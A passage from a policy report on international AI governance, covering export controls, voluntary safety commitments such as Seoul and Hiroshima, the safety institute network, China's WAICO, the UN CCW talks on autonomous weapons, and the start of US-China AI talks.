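The opposite worry is that a developer short of chips will use the ones it has to improve capability and neglect safety tests. Race models include such cases, but they also include cases in which a rival with more resources becomes more dangerous. The shortage takes up some engineering time at Chinese laboratories. But Moonshot's precaution and DeepSeek's new risk policy both came while controls were in force, so a shortage of chips does not make safety work impossible.

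A better test of whether chip supply limits a company's safety work would be to compare that work before and after the supply changes. Tencent or Alibaba could provide such a comparison if Beijing releases the H200s held in Hong Kong. Their safety testing should become more thorough if a lack of chips was holding it back. If it doesn't, regulation or company priorities would be more likely explanations for the limited testing.

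Export controls may harm openness more than they harm testing. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and a company accused of this has reason to publish little about how it trained a model. A chip shortage also makes it more attractive to copy the abilities of a rival's model through distillation, which does not automatically copy the filters that run on the rival's servers.

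### Can conditions raise foreign standards?

The best evidence that conditions on access to American technology can change how foreign companies behave comes from G42, an Emirati AI company. Under American pressure, G42 began removing Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 made these expensive changes because it wanted American technology and had no equally good alternative.

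The better a buyer's alternative, the less an exporting government can ask in return for its chips. Suppose a data-centre company would earn $100 million a year with American chips and $70 million with Chinese ones. It will accept American conditions that cost it up to $30 million a year. If Chinese chips improve enough to earn it $90 million, that limit falls to $10 million. The buyer's government can also reject the bargain altogether, as Beijing did when it restricted imports of chips that Washington had approved for export.

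Export conditions are therefore most promising where buyers want American technology and their governments let them buy it, so they are a weak tool against China. They could also cover more than theft and resale. A licence for a large chip cluster could require anyone training a frontier model on it to test for dangerous capabilities and show an independent auditor the results. Washington could more easily demand this of a Saudi developer, for example, if federal law required the same tests of American companies such as OpenAI, which it currently does not.

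## Alliances, coalitions and non-binding declarations

A government that sets safety conditions alone may lose customers and influence, as the United States did with armed drones, to one that asks for less. Several governments acting together can cover more of the market, or more of the world's armed forces, without waiting for a rival to agree. By late 2026 such groups had agreed on many principles for AI and run some joint tests, but had created few enforceable duties. The clearest change in conduct came from a promise with a deadline that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

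### How a group can act before its rivals

Shared principles give officials in each country a text to cite when they write their own rules. Joint testing is more demanding, because laboratories that run the same test on the same model soon find out whether they define "safe" the same way. Allied forces need equipment that works together, so a safeguard in a shared system reaches every country that uses it. A group can also reserve benefits, such as access to intelligence or technology, for those who meet its conditions.

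Some benefits could attract rivals too. If ten governments each required a developer to run a separate $2 million test, the developer would pay $20 million. If they accepted one another's results, it would pay only $2 million, and a Chinese company that wanted to sell in those countries would have the same reason to take the test. The action plan released at China's 2025 World AI Conference proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

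The main arrangements differ in who belongs to them and what members accept:

| Arrangement | Members | What they accept | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | 32 allies | Six principles for military AI | Each ally |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Ten measures for military AI | Each state |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Companies that choose to apply it | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI | Companies report on themselves |
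| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Risk thresholds and a published safety framework | No appointed body |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at launch | Shared methods and joint tests | Not applicable |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Legal duties, once it is in force | The parties, using one another's reports |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 38 signatories by November 2026 | Cooperation and a share of the budget | No inspection role |

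### NATO's principles

In October 2021 NATO's members agreed that their military AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable and traceable, reliable, governable, and as free as possible of unintended bias. "Governable" means that operators can detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system or switch it off. Apart from lawfulness, the list closely follows principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. It therefore required little change from the United States, but it gave allies without their own policy a starting point.

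NATO can apply the principles directly to systems it buys for its own commands. Each ally has to turn the principles into orders, purchasing conditions and training for its own forces. In 2023, a board of national representatives began work on a certification standard that would help engineers check a system against the principles. No public record shows how each country applies them.

Shared software may matter more than the text of NATO's principles. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the targeting system that US forces later used in Iran, for its operational command. Officers at several allied headquarters will see the same warnings about old intelligence and have the same ability to dismiss them. If the allies insisted that officers give a written reason before overriding such a warning, Palantir could add that step for all of them. But shared equipment spreads weak safeguards just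 as easily, and most allies depend on American suppliers. Because NATO decides by consensus, the United States can't rewrite the principles alone, but it could block any attempt to tighten them.

### The Political Declaration

The United States took many of the same ideas beyond NATO in February 2023, when it proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the ten measures in the final version, from that November, endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, carry out legal reviews, train operators, test systems throughout their life, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out.

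States that had endorsed the declaration met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on testing, accountability and oversight. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

It is hard to find a weapon that the declaration stopped or delayed. The United States already had a directive on autonomous weapons that covered most of the declaration's measures, so it could endorse the text without changing anything. Endorsement might have led a country without such a directive to start writing one. The number of endorsing states that have since published a procedure for approving autonomous weapons would be better evidence of the declaration's effect than the number of endorsements, but the declaration does not require states to report.

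### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which unlike the declaration initially had Chinese support. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, traces how the two largest military powers dropped out:

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
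|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

Russia was not invited to The Hague, and Israel attended but did not endorse the document. At A Coruña, 85 states attended. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the 35 states that signed on the day accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States were to share information on national oversight only where this was "consistent with national security".

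Most of that resembles what the United States had asked other countries to endorse in 2023, so the content alone is a poor explanation for its refusal. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates saying that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The refusal also fits the Pentagon's decision a month earlier to put speed first.

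The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including 24 of NATO's 32 members. The United States did not endorse it, and neither did Poland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which all border Russia. These four may not want even a voluntary limit that Russia ignores. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and endorsed the document, so the border does not by itself explain the four states' absence. Dawn reports that one summit participant told Reuters that seeing AI move fast "also increases the urgency to keep working on its responsible use".

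The remaining states did not agree on anything stronger without the great powers. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process made five core recommendations in 2025. The A Coruña document included two of them, which were to ground military AI in ethics and international law and to have national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help countries with less knowledge. RSIS attributes the first omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on their arsenals. Two nuclear-armed states, France and Britain, endorsed the document. RSIS attributes the other two omissions to the cost of maintaining new bodies.

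The American record is the strongest evidence that such declarations do not bind a government that has changed its mind. The United States endorsed the first two documents and later loosened its own military safeguards, and other endorsing states had no procedure for objecting. In February, when no fourth summit had been announced, RSIS recommended that any such summit focus on putting guardrails into practice instead of producing another document.

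### Seoul and Hiroshima

A voluntary promise has probably changed conduct if those who made it acted afterwards, close to its deadline, and had little other reason to act then. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments partly meet these conditions. Sixteen companies signed them in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

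Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks don't show whether the commitments had any effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first eleven days of February 2025, which is hard to explain without the commitments' deadline. The deadline had less effect on quality, since xAI released only a draft and then missed its own date for finishing it.

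Comparing signatories with other companies also gives some evidence that the promise had an effect. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed. By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, five of those seven had published a framework, while Mistral and Z.ai had not. Neither of the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had one. The companies that signed were often those already inclined to publish, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

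The signatories' most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. It has fared worst of their commitments. Companies set the thresholds themselves, so they can avoid a breach by changing them. The four highest-scoring companies in the index have all weakened earlier pledges to pause.

A suspected breach brings public criticism at most. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google had published a short report about three weeks after the release and maintained that it was honouring its commitments, and no body was responsible for settling the dispute.

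Chinese companies have their own voluntary commitments, and the number of signatories had risen from 17 to 22 by July 2025. An update that month added a promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety and broadened another to cover misuse in high-risk settings. Concordia AI found that the update did not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent, and that the companies' disclosures were still too generic to show what any one of them did. Unlike the Seoul text, the update did not call for companies to publish a document by a set date.

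The G7, a group of seven large democracies, chose to rely on reporting. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing before release, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, then developed a way to monitor companies that adopt the code, as Microsoft noted in 2024. The twenty organisations that filed reports in the first round, in 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic but no Chinese developer.

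Those companies describe their own practices, and the OECD does not grade them. A common questionnaire still makes it easier to see which questions a company has avoided. But most of what the largest developers reported was already in their safety frameworks, so the code's effect is harder to detect than the Seoul deadline's.

### The safety institutes change their name

Governments that want to check companies' answers need people who can test models. In November 2024 the EU formed an international network with the AI safety institutes, or equivalent offices, of nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

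Dropping "safety" from the name matched the change at the American institute earlier that year. It may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, since a government that opposes international regulation can still support better measurement. However, it left the network with a narrower mandate, which covers how to measure a dangerous capability but not how much of it is acceptable.

The network's joint tests have dealt with problems that a single institute would struggle to solve. In one, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers found they could not rely on an AI system to grade the answers without human checks. A later exercise covered AI agents that might leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. These results improve test methods, but members do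 not have to act on them, and no model needs the network's approval.

China is not a member. It has set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions. An official publicly confirmed in July 2025 that the government backs it. Others can still test Chinese models without China's participation, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but Chinese testers then have no part in choosing the methods and so have less reason to accept a result that embarrasses a Chinese company.

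### A binding convention that few states have ratified

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires parties to make their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first signatories, in September 2024, included Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU, Irish Tech News reports. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

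Signing the convention does not make its duties binding. It takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a Council of Europe member. In August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, counted no ratifications, overlooking the EU's. The convention therefore probably still needed four more ratifications nearly two years after it opened for signature.

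Even then, its effect on frontier developers may be small. National defence is outside its scope, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Each state also chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or to take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". This flexibility made it easier for countries with different legal systems to sign, but two parties can both comply while placing very different requirements on the same company.

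### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025 but gave few details. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of that month. By 9 November, the agreement had 38 signatories and China had become the first to ratify it, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

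Any state may apply to join without first meeting a safety standard. Magliveras explains that the agreement covers only civilian AI and takes effect after three ratifications. The organisation is supposed to help members build AI capacity, match those who need technology with those who supply it, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source AI. Members pay annual contributions and can leave with a year's notice. Companies may also give money if the council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims, so AI developers could fund a body that coordinates rules for them.

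The council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds vote, with at least two-thirds of members present. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those 26, fewer than half of all members, could adopt a common position on AI rules. Magliveras thinks the organisation might eventually produce binding principles, but its current functions do not include checking whether members comply. An article on Völkerrechtsblog had proposed a much stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

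China's offer to developing countries is mostly practical. Botswana Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* reports that President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. A government with no frontier developer may reasonably care more about weather warnings than about another declaration on catastrophic risk. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina's *Forum* that China was betting on countries "priced out of frontier US models" and wary of following rules they had no part in making. Schaefer added that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful, and wanted to see a broader range of members before believing in this one.

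In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová argues that sudden US licence requirements for Anthropic's models make China look like the more predictable partner. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. If so, the organisation's effect on safety depends on what behaviour Chinese developers train into their models. China could propose, without American consent, that any model WAICO helps to distribute must pass published tests for hijacking and misuse. That would do more for users in countries such as Kenya than another statement of principle.

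In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can make state control of information seem normal by training officials and convening governments, without replacing existing bodies, and that members can then promote such control elsewhere. The agreement is too new to test either prediction.

### Does leaving rivals out help?

States can agree quickly on a vague text even when a rival takes part. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks at the opening of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both powers also supported the Hague document. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year without the United States, but it also requires very little of its members.

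Exclusion is more useful when the text is demanding. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left a forum in which any state could block agreement, and finished a treaty in December 1997 after about fourteen months. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries eventually did, and many destroyed their stocks. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A group can set a strict norm without its rivals and maintain it for decades, but still lose the members that feel most exposed to those rivals.

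AI coalitions still overlap rather than forming two separate blocs. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, endorsed the A Coruña document and signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia signed the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention and, like Pakistan, endorsed the A Coruña document. Governments can accept both Chinese training and European principles because none of these texts forbids it. That would change if a group made its benefits conditional on giving up the other side's technology, as the United States did when it required G42 to remove Chinese equipment.

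Such a condition may be justified for security, but it is a poor way to spread a safety norm, because a country that leaves the group also gives up its tests. A coalition loses little by publishing its tests, and outsiders can then adopt them without joining, as DeepSeek appears to have borrowed from the EU's code.

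## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Coalitions can write strict rules partly because they leave out the states most likely to object. The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons include all the big military powers, and any of them can block an agreement. In November 2026, most states at a conference in Geneva wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia and the United States did not. The conference therefore gave diplomats two more years to write a text, which may never become binding.

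### The expert group and the consensus rule

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them. The newest protocol dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold follows the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert and favours a treaty.

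The CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 after three informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023, they told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair then drafted a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

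Consensus is stricter here than in a standards committee, because an objection from any of the 128 member states blocks a decision, even one about the agenda. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, because delegations had accepted a shortened format and skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

Governments are more likely to discuss their weapons under the consensus rule because they cannot be outvoted, and limits are worth more if the main arms producers accept them. Japan made this argument to the UN in 2024. If Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a treaty, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of these neighbours.

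### What counts as autonomous, and as control

In the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the group's working definition covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The version adopted in September 2026 excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

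Suppose an army has one model of drone and three ways of using it:

- An operator picks a tank on a screen, and software steers the drone to it. This falls outside the definition.
- A commander sends the drone to search a stretch of empty desert for an hour and attack any tank it finds. This falls inside, and most proposals would allow it under conditions.
- The drone patrols a city for a week and attacks anyone it classifies as a fighter. The Red Cross wants a ban on this use.

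The exclusion covers much of the AI that armed forces have used in combat, including software that recommends targets to an officer.

States also disagree about what people must be able to do once a weapon is active. Supporters of a treaty ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that people understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee its effects, limit where and when it operates, and remain able to stop it. A background paper from the group's chair instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a term listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

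"Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere, while "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary. That flexibility makes sense for a ship with seconds to stop a missile, but it also lets each government decide what its own context requires. The practical measures in the group's September report are more informative than either term. They include limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible.

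### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. In the version described by Reuters (2026), the ban would cover systems that cannot comply with existing international law. This ban alone would add little, since using such weapons is already illegal. Any additional protection would have to come from bans on particular designs and rules on how to use other autonomous weapons.

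The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed wording for both. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence or proximity can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Criminals or armed groups could also obtain the weapons, and police might adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

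The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military target, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops may be full of commuters again by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was gone by August 2026.

In August, the ICRC said it was essential to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It later noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was missing from the final text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports, citing a Washington Post investigation, that American and Russian representatives removed several safeguards from the draft. The group then adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to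 the transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting (UN, 2026).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference, which the CCW holds every five years, had to decide what the group would do next. Governments arrived with very different plans:

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama) | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
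| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the EU speak. Russia then blocked the agenda, and the conference had to cancel some formal meetings.

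Delegates worked on Schialer's proposal behind closed doors. The most detailed account of how its wording changed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
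| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly forced the last change by objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that allowed negotiations of any kind. Treaty supporters made the earlier concessions to try to win over both Russia and the United States. Løvold does not name the country behind each of Thursday's alternatives, but blames both powers for weakening the text.

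### Comparing the accounts with the final document

The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised the adopted document in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), or "No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons". The document records that the week ended without states adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, but it names no objectors and gives no reasons. The case that Russia was responsible therefore rests on accounts from participants and reporters. These accounts agree, since diplomats also told Reuters about Russian objections, in a report that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

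Every overnight objection that Løvold attributes to a single country came from Russia. The strongest evidence of American opposition is a working paper of 4 November, in which the United States asked for a non-binding text. It got the ten meeting days a year it wanted, but not its five-year timetable or a decision that the text would be voluntary.

Løvold overstates the case in saying that the new instrument has "no clear content". The group has to specify how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It must also consider whether that law needs developing, and recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements and moved the group from producing elements for a text to writing the text itself.

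The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, could therefore reasonably call the outcome progress. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", which the outcome did not include.

Losing the word "negotiate" probably hurt the treaty's supporters less than the overnight struggle suggests, because Russia could have blocked the finished protocol in 2028 even under Schialer's mandate. In practice, they lost ten meeting days over two years, the presumption that the result would be a protocol, and any instruction to include prohibitions.

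### The reasons states give

Russia argues that the existing law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Existing law does require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon it uses, and a badly written ban could prohibit air defences that have protected ships for decades. But the law was written for people who know what they are attacking, and it does not specify how large an area a commander may let a drone search, or for how long. Two armies could both claim to obey it while setting very different limits on their weapons.

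The United States prefers voluntary rules because governments can revise them as technology changes and apply them without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. More accurate guidance could spare people near a target. The argument about speed is weaker, because the American timetable would have produced a first version about a year after Schialer's draft protocol. But a protocol would still need ratifications, and the one adopted in 2003 took three years to enter into force. Voluntary rules are also easy to abandon, as the United States showed when it declined to endorse the A Coruña document.

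China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them narrowly, as weapons that operate without any human control, that nobody can switch off, and that learn and change on their own. A narrow ban would be easier to agree on and would still allow defensive systems. It would also restrict China very little, because few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop. China abstained when a General Assembly committee called for negotiations in October 2026. It may have wanted to keep its options open, or it may have had doubts about the definition.

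The treaty's supporters argue that militaries are deploying these weapons faster than diplomats are writing rules. A binding treaty would set the same specific limits for soldiers, courts and arms buyers in every country that joined. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters in its headline, while JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. JURIST's more cautious description is safer, because Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

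### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons are nonbinding recommendations. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both.

By 2026, the United States had changed sides. On 29 October, the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a vote, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

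The 163 yes votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary and a government that wants only guidelines could vote yes. The vote does show that few states openly oppose negotiations, and that those few include both American allies and adversaries.

The Assembly has also discussed these weapons outside the CCW. In May 2025 it held two days of informal consultations in New York, where more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the convention could take part. It addresses military AI more broadly in a separate series of resolutions, the first of which passed in December 2024 with only Russia and North Korea voting against. Discussions in 2026 added a new UN forum on norms for military AI, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026). Such a forum can discuss targeting software like that used in Iran, which the CCW group's definition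 excludes, but it cannot make binding rules.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The group meets next in March and again from late August 2027, and it must adopt its 2028 report by consensus. Supporters who stay can keep Russia and the United States talking about practical limits, and the September report shows that both will accept some. But if the past three years are a guide, in each round negotiators will remove whatever either country dislikes.

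Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the conference that states could also make a formal proposal under the CCW if they failed to agree on a mandate. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members (at least 65 of the 128) require a conference on a new protocol. That conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so opponents could still claim a veto at that stage.

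A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could use majority voting and include the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people. Its supporters would not give up any power to bind unwilling states, because a CCW protocol also binds only the states that ratify it. They would lose regular discussions with the main arms producers, and probably the participation of some US allies that do not want to sign a treaty the United States opposes. Japan's objection would also remain, since states that accepted the limits could face neighbours that had not.

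### What the mine and cluster munition bans changed

States have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. The first ban was the landmine treaty, which came after the CCW tightened its rules on mines in 1996 without banning them. Norway later led talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states agreed on a ban in May 2008, after about fifteen months. More than 110 states have joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

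The bans changed how the states that joined behaved. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to this decline. The number has since risen to about 6,000 a year.

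Major powers that did not join the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also changed their behaviour, but less reliably. In 2014 the United States promised to use anti-personnel mines only in defence of South Korea. It withdrew that promise in 2020, restored it in 2022 and agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024. Textron, then the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. In 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster shells from its stocks. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine. The treaties made these weapons more embarrassing to sell and use, but did not stop governments that believed they needed them in a major war.

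China's landmine stockpile fell from an estimated 110 million to what China says is fewer than 5 million. The landmine treaty may have influenced this, but China had also accepted the CCW's 1996 rules, which outlawed some of its older mines. Weak rules inside the CCW can thus affect a power that would never accept a ban. They can also coexist with a ban treaty, since the United States, Russia and China are all bound by the CCW's mine protocol.

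The history of cluster munitions suggests that the order in which states write the two texts matters. After the ban, the United States and others proposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have covered large producers. More than 50 states objected that it would legitimise weapons they had just banned, and the talks failed in 2011. If states write an autonomous weapons treaty first, its members could be just as unwilling to accept a modest CCW text.

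Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than mines. A mine injures people in a recognisable way and leaves fragments that investigators can identify. A software change may let a drone that an operator once controlled choose its own targets, and its wreckage may look the same in either case. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would give outsiders a simpler rule to cite than a general demand for human control, but they would still need evidence of whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

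## Talks between the United States and China, and how compliance could be checked

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, and they can negotiate without the other 126 members of the CCW. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The agreement does not limit what their companies or armed forces may build. If they ever agree on limits, each will need a way to check whether the other is complying.

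### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on official AI talks in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

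In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. It is narrow, since either country could honour it while using AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend a response. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

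The Geneva channel lapsed after Biden left office. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran it had neither the skill to test frontier models nor the authority to regulate them.

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China announced that the summit had led to a new dialogue, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time. The two governments were also in open dispute over AI. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil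 American models. China called the charge "groundless".

Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

### Two accounts of one agreement

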